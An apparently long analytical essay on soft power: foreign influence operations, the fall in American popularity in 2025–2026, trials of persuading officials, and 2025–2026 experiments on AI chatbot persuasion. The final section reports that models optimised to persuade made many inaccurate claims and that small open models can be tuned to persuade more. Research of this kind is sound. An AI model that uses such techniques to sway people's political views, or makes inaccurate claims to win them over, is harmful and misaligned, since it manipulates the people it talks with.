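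In February 2026 OpenAI reported on a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. The user seems to have gone ahead with other tools, and the posts OpenAI found drew little engagement.

Governments have disclosed more about Russian influence operations than about their effects. In May 2025 Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, attributed 77 operations since 2023 to a Russian group known as Storm-1516, which uses invented witnesses and AI-generated video. Some of its stories reached millions of people after well-known accounts repeated them. In 2016, most Russian posts also reached Americans through retweets by people they already followed.

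Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a website with Russian links before and after it began using AI to write its articles. With AI, it published more than twice as many articles a day, and readers in a survey found them about as persuasive as before. This increase in output does not mean that the site reached more readers or became more convincing. Levin makes a similar point about fake news in his interview: "the bottleneck is knowing which fake news changes votes".

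The developers' reports cover only campaigns that the companies detected on their own products, so they omit operators who run open models on their own computers, where no developer can see what they write. The companies also have an interest in showing that they caught the operators early. None of the reports measures whether anyone changed their vote.

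## The fall in American popularity since 2025

Every spring the Pew Research Center asks people abroad what they think of the United States. In the 20 countries it has polled every year since 2023, the median share with a favourable view fell from 58% in 2023 to 36% in 2026 (Schulman, Silver and colleagues 2026, *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.*). American military and economic strength changed very little over those years. If attraction brings a country cooperation, this fall should have reduced the cooperation Washington gets.

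The fall in American popularity since 2025 is a messy test of soft power because hard power caused much of it. A tariff threat can anger voters while frightening their government into a concession. Anyone who simply compared popularity with cooperation might therefore conclude that being disliked makes other governments more cooperative.

### What moves a country's image

Governments try to improve their image by sending their leaders abroad. *Does Public Diplomacy Sway Foreign Public Opinion?* (Goldsmith, Horiuchi and Matush, 2021) measured the effect using Gallup's World Poll, which records the date of each interview. In 38 countries, Gallup happened to be interviewing people when a leader from one of nine major states arrived. The paper compared people interviewed in the five days before a visit began with people interviewed in the five days after, using 32,456 respondents and 86 visits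 between 2008 and 2018. Leaders don't plan their trips around Gallup's schedule, so the two groups should have differed only in whether the visit had started.

On average, approval of the visiting leader's performance rose by 2.3 percentage points and disapproval fell by 1.4. The rise in approval lasted up to 20 days and was about 41% of the typical yearly change in approval of a foreign leader. Approval did not change in the 17 cases where the researchers found no press coverage of the visitor's public events, and it rose by 3 points in the others. Leaving out visits that came with aid, business deals or threats lowered the average rise only to 1.9 points, so they were not the main reason for it. According to Dartmouth, the American college where Horiuchi teaches, leaders in their first year in office gained about twice as much as those who had served five years or more.

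The gain lasted mainly among people who had held no opinion of the visitor, while the fall in disapproval faded sooner. Visits should therefore have the least effect where people have already made up their minds. Goldsmith and Horiuchi's 2009 article, *Spinning the Globe?*, found a similar pattern in visits by American leaders after the attacks of September 2001. The visits at first greatly improved foreign opinion of American policy, but the effect weakened once the Iraq war began and the international press reported the uglier side of the war on terror. There was some evidence that visits eventually backfired. Goldsmith and Horiuchi's explanation is that a visit can't persuade people who don't believe the leader.

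### How far opinion fell

The median share of people across 20 countries who viewed the United States favourably fell to 54% in 2024 and 48% in 2025, then by another 12 points in 2026. China's median rose from 32% in 2023 to 46% in 2026, when it overtook the American one. Pew Research Center (2026) polled 36 countries between February and May 2026, and in 25 of them more people had a favourable view of China than of the United States. The United States kept a clear lead in six: Israel, Japan, India, South Korea, the Philippines and Poland.

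Huang points out that nearly half of the 36 countries are middle-income, the group where China does best. That affects the count of 25, but it can't explain the change over time in the 20-country median, which compares the same countries every year. He also cites Gallup's figures for 2025, in which a median of 31% approved of American leadership and disapproval exceeded approval by a record 15 points.

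Some of the steepest falls were among old allies. *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of Canadians who called the United States a reliable partner fell from 83% in 2022 to 35% in 2026, while the share of Germans fell from 83% to 39%. But the share of Mexicans with a favourable view of the United States rose from 29% in 2025 to 40% in 2026, and Hungarians were slightly more likely to call it reliable in 2026 than in 2022.

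The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and nearly all of Pew's interviews that year took place afterwards. A regression by Wike and colleagues suggests that attitudes worsened in some countries as the war went on. But the war cannot explain the fall in Canada, where the share of people with a favourable view of the United States dropped from 54% in 2024 to 34% in 2025 and then barely moved (SaskNow, *Fewer Canadians see U.S. as ‘reliable’ as global confidence in Washington sags*, 2026).

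Nigeria shows the effect of policy more clearly. Its Muslims and Christians share a country and its media, and American films and universities were the same for both groups, but Nigerians did not all see American conduct in the same way. In late 2025 Trump threatened to intervene there on behalf of Christians, and American forces struck Islamist militants in the north-west that December. Favourable views of the United States fell from 73% to 36% in a year among Nigerian Muslims. Among Christians, 82% still viewed the country favourably, and confidence in Trump rose by 6 points.

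### Closing the aid agency and cutting the broadcasters

While opinion of the United States was falling, the Trump administration dismantled much of what earlier governments had built to improve it. It froze most foreign aid in January 2025, cancelled more than 80% of the programmes of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), and closed the agency on 1 July, moving what remained into the State Department.

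Voice of America had been broadcasting in 49 languages to 362 million people, according to the German broadcaster DW. In March 2025 Trump ordered deep cuts to its parent agency, which also oversees Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, and the agency put about 1,300 Voice of America employees on leave. Radio Free Asia, which the same agency funds, stopped producing news that October for lack of money.

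The courts have since ruled against much of this. In March 2026 a federal judge found that Kari Lake, the Trump ally running the parent agency, held her post unlawfully, which voided the layoffs she had ordered (Axios, *Judge rules Kari Lake's tenure leading USAGM was invalid*, 2026). Ten days later he ordered 1,042 employees back to work, and the government appealed. An appeals court later held that officials had also broken the law when they tried to fire the station's director, but the ruling left the wider dispute unresolved (TheWrap, *Appeals Court Rules Kari Lake Illegally Fired Voice of America Director*).

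The rulings have not restored Voice of America's old service. The station now operates in fewer than ten languages, according to ČT24's Czech report on the appeal, *Trumpova vláda propustila ředitele Hlasu Ameriky nelegálně, rozhodl soud*. At the end of November 2026, journalists and unions were still asking the judge to make the agency disclose its plans for reviving the station (Brill 2026, *Reporters, Unions Want USAGM To Explain VOA Revival Plan*).

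These cuts probably explain little of the fall that Pew measured. Of the eight issues that Wike and colleagues asked about, Trump's approval was highest on humanitarian aid, at a median of 37%. In Kenya, which had received a great deal of American aid, 65% approved. Wike and colleagues did not ask whether people knew about the cuts, however. Many of Voice of America's listeners also live in places such as China, Iran and North Korea, which are not among Pew's 36 countries, so Pew's figures will not show whether those listeners come to think worse of the United States.

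### Where governments gave way

In June 2025 NATO's members agreed at The Hague to spend 5% of their national income on defence and related needs by 2035, as Trump had demanded. Only Spain openly insisted it could manage with much less. In July the European Union accepted a 15% American tariff on most of its exports and promised to drop its tariffs on American industrial goods. Japan settled for the same rate and pledged $550 billion of investment in the United States.

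Canada's case is the most striking because its government had just won an election by promising to stand up to Trump. On 27 June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks over a Canadian tax on large technology companies. Two days later, just before the first payments were due, Canada scrapped the tax.

Admiration had little to do with any of these concessions. Wike and colleagues found in 2026 that only 8% of Germans and 17% of Canadians approved of Trump's handling of tariffs. In *Trump's failed strong-arming of allies on Iran* (Leicester and Burrows, 2026), Amanda Sloat, a former US national security adviser, said that Europe's need for American help in Ukraine had kept its leaders quiet for much of 2025.

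The NATO pledge is harder to classify than the tariff deals. Governments agreed to the spending target Trump wanted, but many did so partly because they no longer trusted him to defend them against Russia. Some of the rise in European defence spending may therefore result from lost American credibility, and the increase could eventually make Europe less dependent on Washington.

Unpopularity may also have made agreement harder to get, even though the outcome doesn't show it. A president whom European voters liked might have got a similar pledge by asking for it, without first casting doubt on the alliance, as this one had to.

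### Where refusing was popular

In January 2025 Canada's Liberal Party trailed the Conservatives by more than 20 points in the polls. Trump then threatened heavy tariffs and kept saying that Canada should become the 51st American state. The Liberals replaced Justin Trudeau with Mark Carney, who campaigned mainly on resisting Trump, and they won the election on 28 April. The change of leader and the threats came so close together that nobody can separate their effects precisely, but a swing that large would be hard to explain without Trump.

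Australia's election five days later is weaker evidence. The governing Labor Party had been level or slightly behind in the polls early in the year and won by a landslide. Voters had begun to associate the opposition leader, Peter Dutton, with Trump, but he also ran a poor campaign, abandoning an unpopular plan to stop civil servants working from home, and interest rates had started to fall.

The dispute over Greenland, a self-governing part of Denmark, left governments less room to compromise. In January 2026 Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs for opposing his attempt to acquire it. Denmark did not yield, the European Parliament suspended work on approving the July trade deal, and within days Trump withdrew the threat. A median of 85% of people in ten European countries disapproved of his handling of Greenland, and a Danish prime minister who gave way would very probably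 have lost office. But no Danish government would have handed Greenland to a popular president either, so the refusal is weak evidence of how much the loss of goodwill mattered.

The war with Iran is a better case, because friendly governments help their allies at sea. Iran responded to the American and Israeli attacks by effectively closing the Strait of Hormuz, through which a fifth of the world's traded oil passes. In March 2026 Trump demanded that other countries send warships to reopen it. Germany, Spain and Italy ruled out taking part for the time being, as Reuters' *US Allies Rebuff Trump’s Request for Support in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports, and Japan had no plans to send ships. Spain also closed its airspace to American military planes, and Italy refused to let some land at one of its bases, according to Axios' *Trump attacks allies, signals Iran war may end without opening Hormuz*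 (2026). Months later European governments still would not join a patrol without a lasting ceasefire, and E&E News' *Allies shrug as US pushes for Strait of Hormuz patrol* linked this to Washington's repeated attacks on its friends.

The refusals had other causes too. Retired naval officers told Leicester and Burrows that escorting ships without Iran's consent would be dangerous while the fighting continued. The United States had no international mandate and had not consulted its allies before attacking. Japan is the clearest example, because its government also sent no ships even though 50% of Japanese still viewed the United States favourably, well above the level in Western Europe.

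Cooperation also continued out of public view. Britain at first barred American bombers from attacking Iran from its bases, then allowed strikes on Iran's missile programme. Britain and France helped Gulf states intercept Iranian drones. NATO's top commander, an American general, told the Senate that most European allies had been "extremely supportive", according to the news site Hvylya. Of the four large West European countries that Washington was berating, Britain had the most favourable view of the United States (41%, against 27% to 31% in France, Spain and Italy) and gave the most help with bases. This fits the idea of soft power, but four countries are very weak evidence, and Pew polled during the quarrel, which may have affected the answers.

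### Decisions that hardly changed

Denmark's arms purchases show that a bitter dispute can have little effect on an existing relationship. In September 2025 Denmark chose a French-Italian air defence system over the American Patriot, and commentators took this as a response to the dispute over Greenland. A month later it ordered 16 more American F-35 fighters, because it already flew them. Sweden, where only 19% of people view the United States favourably, joined Denmark and Norway in August 2025 to buy about $500 million of American weapons for Ukraine. Australia kept paying for American submarines under AUKUS, its defence pact with Washington and London. Spain dropped its plans to buy the F-35, but it had also been considering European aircraft.

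The UN General Assembly's annual vote condemning the American embargo on Cuba moved towards the American position as the United States became less popular. The resolution passed by 187 to 2 with one abstention in 2024, and by 165 to 7 with 12 abstentions in October 2025, after heavy American lobbying. The countries that shifted included Poland, Ukraine and the Baltic states, which depend on American protection and resented Cuban links to Russia's war.

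Overall rates of agreement with the United States at the UN would be a misleading measure of American influence in this period, because Washington changed its own positions. In February 2025 it voted with Russia against a resolution on Ukraine that its European allies had drafted. The allies were voting as they had before, so their disagreement with the United States on that vote is not evidence that it lost influence.

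### Does salience explain the pattern?

In 2003, governments' decisions matched public opinion of American policy most closely on Iraq, the most salient of three requests. The table applies the same idea to decisions since 2025, based on a rough judgement of how much ordinary voters cared about each.

| Issue | Salience | What most governments did |
|---|---|---|
| Greenland | High | Refused |
| Warships for Hormuz | High | Refused |
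| Tariff deals | High | Gave way |
| NATO spending | Moderate | Gave way |
| Arms purchases | Mostly low | Little change |
| UN vote on Cuba | Low | A few moved towards Washington |

Salience explains Greenland, Hormuz and the low-profile decisions well, but it explains tariffs poorly. Europeans cared about tariffs and disliked them as much as they disliked Trump's designs on Greenland, but their governments accepted a deal, probably because voters stood to lose from either a deal or a trade war. A German car worker could be furious with Trump and still want Berlin to avoid a trade war that might close his factory. Sending a frigate to the Gulf offered him no such protection. When an issue is salient, leaders consider voters' views, but they have to weigh more than voters' anger at Washington.

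None of these cases has a control group. We can't observe what Canada would have done if Trump had left it alone, and opinion fell furthest in the countries he threatened most, so the effects of the threats are hard to separate from those of lost popularity. A researcher could compare changes in government decisions in Sweden, where the share calling the United States reliable fell by 52 points, with those in Hungary, where it rose by 6. But Washington was also treating Viktor Orbán's government far better than Sweden's, and that alone could produce a difference.

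### How long should one wait?

Nye does not say how long soft power takes to affect what governments do, and his examples range from months (Turkey in 2003) to decades (Yakovlev). If it can take decades, nothing governments did by late 2026 could count against his account.

Opinion of the United States may recover before its fall has any slow effect on governments' decisions. Huang notes that favourable views of the country rose sharply when Joe Biden replaced Trump in 2021, and the same could happen after the next change of president. But some decisions made while the United States is unpopular will last longer than the unpopularity. An air force that chooses a European fighter will fly it for thirty years or more, and Canada's review of its order for 88 F-35s, which Carney began in March 2025, is one place to look for a lasting effect. A researcher would have to separate the influence of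 voters' dislike of Trump from that of the air force's worry that Washington might one day withhold spare parts.

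## Persuading officials directly: exchanges, briefings and lobbying

The Soviet advisers who had met Westerners are the best-known example of officials being persuaded directly, but a few remarkable careers can't show how often this works. Larger studies have followed foreign students and army officers over decades, and researchers have run randomised trials on mayors and legislators. In nearly all the trials, the persuaders were researchers, lobbyists or constituents from the same country as the officials. The trials therefore show whether officials can be persuaded at all, but a foreign power would find it harder to persuade them.

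### Students who go home

Many scholarship programmes rest on the hope that students who go abroad will make their own country more democratic. Spilimbergo (2009) tested this idea in *Democracy and Foreign Education*. An earlier draft, *Foreign Students and Democracy* (Spilimbergo, 2006), describes the UNESCO data, which cover foreign university students from 1950 onwards. Their number grew from about 50,000 to more than 2 million by 2002.

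For each country, he calculated the average democracy score of the places where its students abroad were studying. If 60% were in a full democracy, scored 1, and 40% in a dictatorship, scored 0, the country's index was 0.6. He then tested whether this index and the number of students abroad predicted how democratic the country was five years later, allowing for how democratic it had been before. He also compared each country with itself over time, so lasting differences between, say, Chile and Iran could not produce the result. Foreign-educated people promoted democracy at home, but only if they had studied in democratic countries.

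People who go abroad already differ from people who stay, which makes it hard to tell what study abroad changes. After the Chilean coup of 1973, many more Chileans went to study abroad, especially in democracies, and Spilimbergo thinks many of them were unhappy with the new regime. In the early 1980s, about five years before democracy returned, Chilean students moved further towards democratic destinations. He takes this as a sign that study abroad helps to bring democracy about. But a society that is already turning against its dictator may send more of its students to democracies, and comparing Chile with itself over time does not remove this problem, because the change happened within Chile. Spilimbergo's result held up in his checks for reverse causation, which makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

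Students who return home are also a selected group. VoxEU's *The Alma Mater effect* notes that a substantial proportion of foreign students settle permanently where they studied. Some who do return do not bring democratic values with them. Pol Pot, who studied in France from 1949 to 1952, led the Cambodian genocide.

What students learn may matter as well as where they study. The Journal of Politics Blog's *Can You Teach Democracy?* reports that leaders educated at British and American universities were more likely to carry out liberal reforms than leaders educated in Western Europe. It attributes the difference to technical students in Western Europe taking fewer courses outside their subject. However, students already inclined towards reform may have been more likely to choose British and American universities.

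Even if study abroad spreads democracy, that differs from soft power in Nye's sense, because a more democratic country won't necessarily do more of what the host country wants. In 2003, for example, Turkey's elected parliament kept American troops out of the country.

### Officers trained in the United States

The United States also trains foreign soldiers, about 76,400 of them from 154 countries in 2015, hoping to win their cooperation and teach them to respect civilian government. *When human capital threatens the Capitol* (Savage and Caverley, 2017) used data on 189 countries from 1970 to 2009 and found that countries whose officers received this training were about twice as likely to have a military coup attempt. The risk rose from 1% to 2% in a given year, according to Savage's *Europe is training military forces in weak states*.

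Savage and Caverley argue that military training differs from other aid because a ruler cannot redirect it. If a foreign government pays for his army's trucks, he can spend the money he saves on a rival security force, but the skills, prestige and friendships that officers gain from training stay with them. Three of the four junior officers who started the 1994 coup in the Gambia had trained in the United States. So had Captain Amadou Sanogo, who took power in Mali in 2012 and wore a US Marine Corps pin.

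Such examples prove little by themselves. Moyar writes in *Aid for Elites* that most armies save their American training places for their best officers, and able, ambitious officers are also the most likely to lead a coup. Sanogo was an exception. He was still a captain at 39, and his superiors had removed him from a job at a military college after a hazing scandal in which five soldiers died. But the selection of officers can't explain why countries that received training had more coups in total, since those officers would have plotted without it too. That comparison could instead be skewed by which countries received training. Washington may send more of it to unstable countries, which would exaggerate the effect, while rulers who fear their own armies may refuse it, which would hide some of the effect.

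The content of the courses probably matters too, since a course on military law could well have different effects from one on infantry tactics. Scharpf and Savage (2025), in *Foreign Training, Course Content, and Political Militarization*, criticise earlier work for paying little attention to what soldiers were taught.

If Savage and Caverley are right, American training attracted many of these officers but did not get Washington what it wanted. Sanogo admired the Marines enough to wear their badge, but he still overthrew an elected president.

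### Telling mayors what works

Trials avoid the problem of who chooses to go abroad, because the researchers decide at random which officials to address. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports the most informative one. At a 2016 convention for newly elected Brazilian mayors, the researchers invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session about reminder letters to taxpayers. A local instructor presented studies showing that such letters get more people to pay, and gave the mayors a short written summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the town halls to ask whether they sent reminders.

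About 32% of the towns in the control group used the letters. Attending the session raised this by 10.3 percentage points. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came, so the invitation raised the use of letters by only about 4 points (10.3 × 0.379). Hjort and colleagues estimated the effect of attending from the effect of the invitation, using the method that Kern and Hainmueller used for East German television. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the true effect of attending could be anywhere from about zero to 21 points.

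Two findings make the result more believable. Finance officials, who had less reason than mayors to flatter the researchers, reported nearly the same effect. The session also had no effect on towns' use of financial incentives for paying tax, so it did not just make mayors keener to collect taxes by any means. But Hjort and colleagues cannot tell whether the research persuaded the mayors or they only needed to hear about the letters.

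The researchers chose a policy that was cheap, easy to carry out and not politically sensitive. Mayors had already told them that they wanted more tax revenue, and a trusted association of Brazilian municipalities organised the convention. A foreign government would seldom make a request under such good conditions.

In a separate experiment, researchers offered 764 officials, mostly mayors, the results of studies on programmes for young children. The officials were willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to see a result. Most changed their estimates after seeing it, though about a quarter did not. They gave American studies as much weight as studies from Colombia and Jamaica, so these officials at least did not dismiss evidence because it came from a rich foreign country.

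### Telling legislators what their voters think

Officials can also learn what their own voters want. In the summer of 2008, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals and sent a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote the way their constituents wanted (*Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, 2011).

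Legislatures are small, so members who received the results may have shared them with members who did not, which would make the two groups more alike and hide part of the effect. Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, tried to allow for this and estimated that the total effect was nearly twice as large. But in a 2016 correction he reported that a coding error had made his estimate incorrect, so it is best ignored.

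The New Mexico trial combined the direct and indirect routes by telling legislators what their voters thought. It worked because the legislators had misjudged or not known what those voters wanted. A foreign embassy could also commission a poll and take it to members of parliament. This would help the embassy only where the public already agreed with it, and a poll paid for by an embassy would probably be less convincing than one from two academics.

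### Lobbyists with good information

Lobbyists say they give busy legislators expertise they would otherwise lack. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, tested this with three real lobbyists, who briefed randomly chosen members of two American state legislatures between 2016 and 2018.

In the first of four experiments, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues met legislators in their offices and explained bills on the subject. The sample was 81 of the 99 members of a southern state's lower house. Legislators publicly sponsored 13.5% of the bills he briefed them on, compared with 16.3% of those nobody had briefed them on. In the other three experiments, a college's lobbyist and the head of a trade association sent about 200 legislators in a northern state a page of research or economic forecasts on college funding and asked for a supportive tweet.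 Between 0% and 2.4% of the legislators who got the material posted one, which was no better than the control groups.

Given their margins of error, these trials were large enough to rule out the lobbyists having raised support by more than about 3 points in any of them. The tweets are a weak measure, since a legislator might help a college without tweeting about it. The lobbying also came after the bills were written, and lobbyists may have more influence over a bill's contents than over who supports it afterwards.

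Camp and colleagues also had a nonpartisan member of the legislature's staff give the veterans' briefing to other legislators, who sponsored 26.7% of the bills. By chance, the staffer had been assigned more of the bills that were popular anyway. After they adjusted for this, his effect fell from about 10 points to 4, with a standard error of 3.1, so it could easily be luck. The abstract presents the result as evidence that the same information works when it comes from a more trusted source. That may be true, but an earlier trial in the same legislature is better evidence that the staffer was effective, because his briefings there raised sponsorship by about 5 points.

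Other trials suggest that the setting and the messenger matter more than the facts. Camp and colleagues describe a trial by Alan Yan in which calls from an interest group's staff did not change legislators' votes, though calls from constituents may have. In another trial, by Christian Grose and colleagues, lobbying a legislator's staff won the legislator's public support only when the lobbyist took the staffer out for a meal, which raised support by about 12 points.

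Research on Congress also finds modest effects. *Lobbying and Democracy* (2025), a working paper on votes about the environment, health care, immigration and trade, finds that conservative groups mostly lobby members from conservative districts. It estimates that lobbying moves votes slightly towards what the district wants. The estimate uses campaign contributions as a stand-in for meetings with lobbyists, which nobody records in full.

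### Money and access

Campaign donations help people get meetings with policymakers. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) worked with a political organisation that tried to arrange meetings between 191 congressional offices and local members who had donated to campaigns. The organisation told a random selection of the offices that the visitors were donors. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times more often when their offices had been told this. In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, Kalla and Broockman stress that the visitors were ordinary people, not famous rich donors, who presumably get even more access.

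The trial does not show why the offices behaved this way. In remarks quoted by ThinkProgress, Kalla and Broockman said officials may have wanted more donations, or may have expected donors to be better informed or more likely to vote. The trial also did not measure what officials did after the meetings. Camp and colleagues' veteran met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him but did not change what they did.

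American law bars foreign governments from donating to campaigns, but the American lobbyists they hire can give their own money.

### Lobbying for foreign governments

Nobody has run a trial like these on behalf of a foreign government. The United States has unusually good records because, since 1938, people who lobby there for foreign governments have had to register and report their work. The records list contacts and payments, but they can't show what an official would have decided without the lobbying. The economists Kishore Gawande, Pravin Krishna and Michael Robbins found in 2006 that American trade barriers were lower in industries where foreign interests were more politically active. This is a correlation, and it concerns companies more than governments.

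After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, a group financed by the exiled Kuwaiti government hired a large American public relations firm. That October a 15-year-old girl told members of Congress that she had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators and leave them to die. Several senators repeated the story before the Senate authorised war by 52 votes to 47. The girl turned out to be the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador, and later investigations did not support her account. Three switched votes would have reversed the result, so the campaign might have been decisive, but President George H. W. Bush had already sent hundreds of thousands of troops to the Gulf. Whatever its effect, the campaign was sharp power by Nye's standard of truth and openness.

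In 2016 Saudi Arabia lobbied hard against a bill that would let the families of people killed on 11 September 2001 sue the Saudi government. President Obama also opposed the bill and vetoed it, but the Senate overrode him by 97 votes to 1. Few senators wanted to explain to voters why they had sided with the Saudi government against those families, and lobbyists probably could not have changed their minds.

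### Do officials respond like ordinary people?

Far more experiments have been done on the public than on officials, so it matters whether officials respond in the same way. Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, collected studies that ran the same experiment on ordinary people and on elites such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. According to Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), he concluded that political scientists overstate the gap between the two groups, and that differences in their attitudes come largely from the kinds of people who make up the elite rather than from their expertise.

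Kertzer compared 162 experimental effects. Elites and the public responded significantly differently in 39 of them, but only 19 of the 162 differences (12%) remained significant after a correction for the number of tests, some of which will show a difference by chance. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed this result but noticed that most of the experiments had changed nobody's mind. Two groups that both ignore a message will look alike, even if they would respond differently to a message that worked. Guntermann and Lenz found only 30 effects that were significant among elites, and the public responded differently in 19 of these (63%).

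The 63% figure is probably too high. Elite samples are often small, so selecting the significant effects also selects those inflated by chance, which will look different from the public's. The real figure probably lies between 12% and 63%, a range too wide to justify applying results from the public to a finance minister.

Curtis Bram of the University of Texas at Dallas ran five experiments on local politicians, state legislators and the public, and found all three groups similarly willing to entrench their own party's power. But survey experiments leave out the colleagues, budgets and voters that officials have to consider.

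### Machine-written letters to legislators

In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether letters written by a computer could pass for letters from constituents. Students wrote letters on six issues, including gun control and taxes, and GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, wrote more in the same style. The researchers sent about 35,000 emails to U.S. state legislators. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* explains that they used the reply rate as a sign of whether an office took a letter seriously.

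In a 2020 trial, legislators answered 17.3% of the human letters and 15.4% of the machine-written ones, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*. On three of the six issues there was no difference. Kreps and Kriner worried that a foreign government could use such letters to mislead legislators about what voters wanted. The New Mexico trial suggests that they were right to worry, since legislators there changed their votes when they learned their constituents' views. But the 2020 trial measured only replies, so it does not show whether machine-written letters would change votes.

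GPT-3 is long out of date, and researchers now study what happens when everybody knows that machines can write letters. Kreps and Maurice Jakesch tested the use of AI in replies from legislators' offices. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* reports that AI help made constituents trust their representatives more, because the replies were more personal. Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025), in *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, ask how merely knowing that a letter may come from a machine changes political attitudes and behaviour. If legislators discount all letters as a result, foreign campaigns that send fake letters will stop working, but genuine constituents will lose influence too.

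### Which requests succeed

The successful trials asked little of officials, but a small request is not enough. A legislator gives up almost nothing by posting a supportive tweet, yet Camp and colleagues' lobbyists could hardly get any. The mayors in Brazil and the legislators in New Mexico received information they could use. Reminder letters bring in money that a mayor wants to spend, and a legislator who knows what the district thinks is less likely to lose the next election. In both cases the information came from people with no obvious stake in the decision, unlike lobbyists and ambassadors.

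None of the trials tested a request for a major sacrifice, like sending soldiers or giving up territory. Evidence on these requests comes from single cases, such as the Soviet pause in nuclear tests, where the effect of persuasion is hard to separate from that of the government's own interests.

A foreign ministry will therefore probably do best with technical requests that suit the other side. In the invented case of the railway signals, a briefing for the transport minister, with good evidence that the signals prevent accidents, would probably have achieved more than the touring exhibition, though the signal-maker in his constituency might still have had more influence on him.

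Getting such a request accepted is a limited kind of power, but it is more than Nye's man had over the children who loved jumping, because the comparison with the control group suggests that some of the Brazilian mayors would not have sent the letters without the session. The mayors already wanted to collect more tax, so Hjort and colleagues only had to change how they went about it.

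## Trials of AI persuasion in 2025 and 2026

Unlike a broadcast or an exhibition, a chatbot can answer each person's objections as they come up. Since 2025, researchers have run large trials to measure how much this changes people's minds, and a few have tested whether it also changes what people do. Nearly all the trials involved ordinary members of the public, so they concern indirect influence on a government, through its people.

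### How researchers measure the effect

In the usual design, participants rate from 0 to 100 how far they agree with a statement, for example that the government should build more nuclear power stations. A computer then randomly assigns each of them to a treatment group, where a language model argues for the statement, or a control group, where a model chats about something neutral, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. Afterwards, everybody rates the statement again, and researchers compare the two groups' second ratings.

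Suppose both groups start at 48, the treatment group ends at 60, and the control group ends at 50. The argument moved opinion by 10 points, not 12, because the control group, which heard no argument, rose by 2. The first ratings make the estimate more precise because they account for much of the variation between people.

These effects are measured in points on a scale of agreement, though researchers usually call them "percentage points". An effect of 10 could mean that everyone moved 10 points, or that a quarter of the participants moved 40 and the rest did not move. It does not mean that one person in ten changed sides.

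### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports what are probably the largest trials of AI persuasion. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults, recruited through a website called Prolific that pays people to take surveys, talked with 19 models about 707 political issues. The models ranged from ones small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. A conversation lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by about 9 points. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

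Bigger models were slightly more persuasive. Using ten times as much computing power in the initial training added about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves, mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

For their own post-training, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and the predictor picked the one it rated most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Models that already had extensive post-training from their developers gained only 0.6 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues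 warn that people with little computing power could make persuasive models this way. Those people would also need tens of thousands of recorded conversations with the listeners' opinions before and after, which are harder to get than the model.

Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence also increased its effect, to 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it simply to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that human campaigners value, appealing to the listener's own moral values and drawing people out with sympathetic questions, did worse than the simple instruction. Across the trials, the versions that made more checkable claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per claim.

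Many of those claims were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of them with an AI search tool and rated 81% as accurate. The tool's ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive features would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

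The false claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims quickly. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. That is mildly reassuring, since a persuader has little to gain from lying on purpose. But a listener who hears 22 claims in nine minutes still has to discard several false ones.

Telling models to use facts does not make all of them more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people: Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and Grok 4. They used the same instruction word for word. In their first experiment it made almost no difference on average, and it cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. Over both experiments it made Claude and Grok more persuasive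 but the GPT models substantially less so. The study covered only two issues, the minimum wage and college fees for illegal immigrants, so it does not overturn a result based on 707 issues, but it suggests that anyone who wants to know how persuasive a new model is has to test that model.

### Chatbots against advertisements

Hause Lin and colleagues ran their trials around real elections and published them in *Nature* in December 2025. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump and fitted its case to each person's stated political preferences. Lin's team ran similar experiments on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs and on the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

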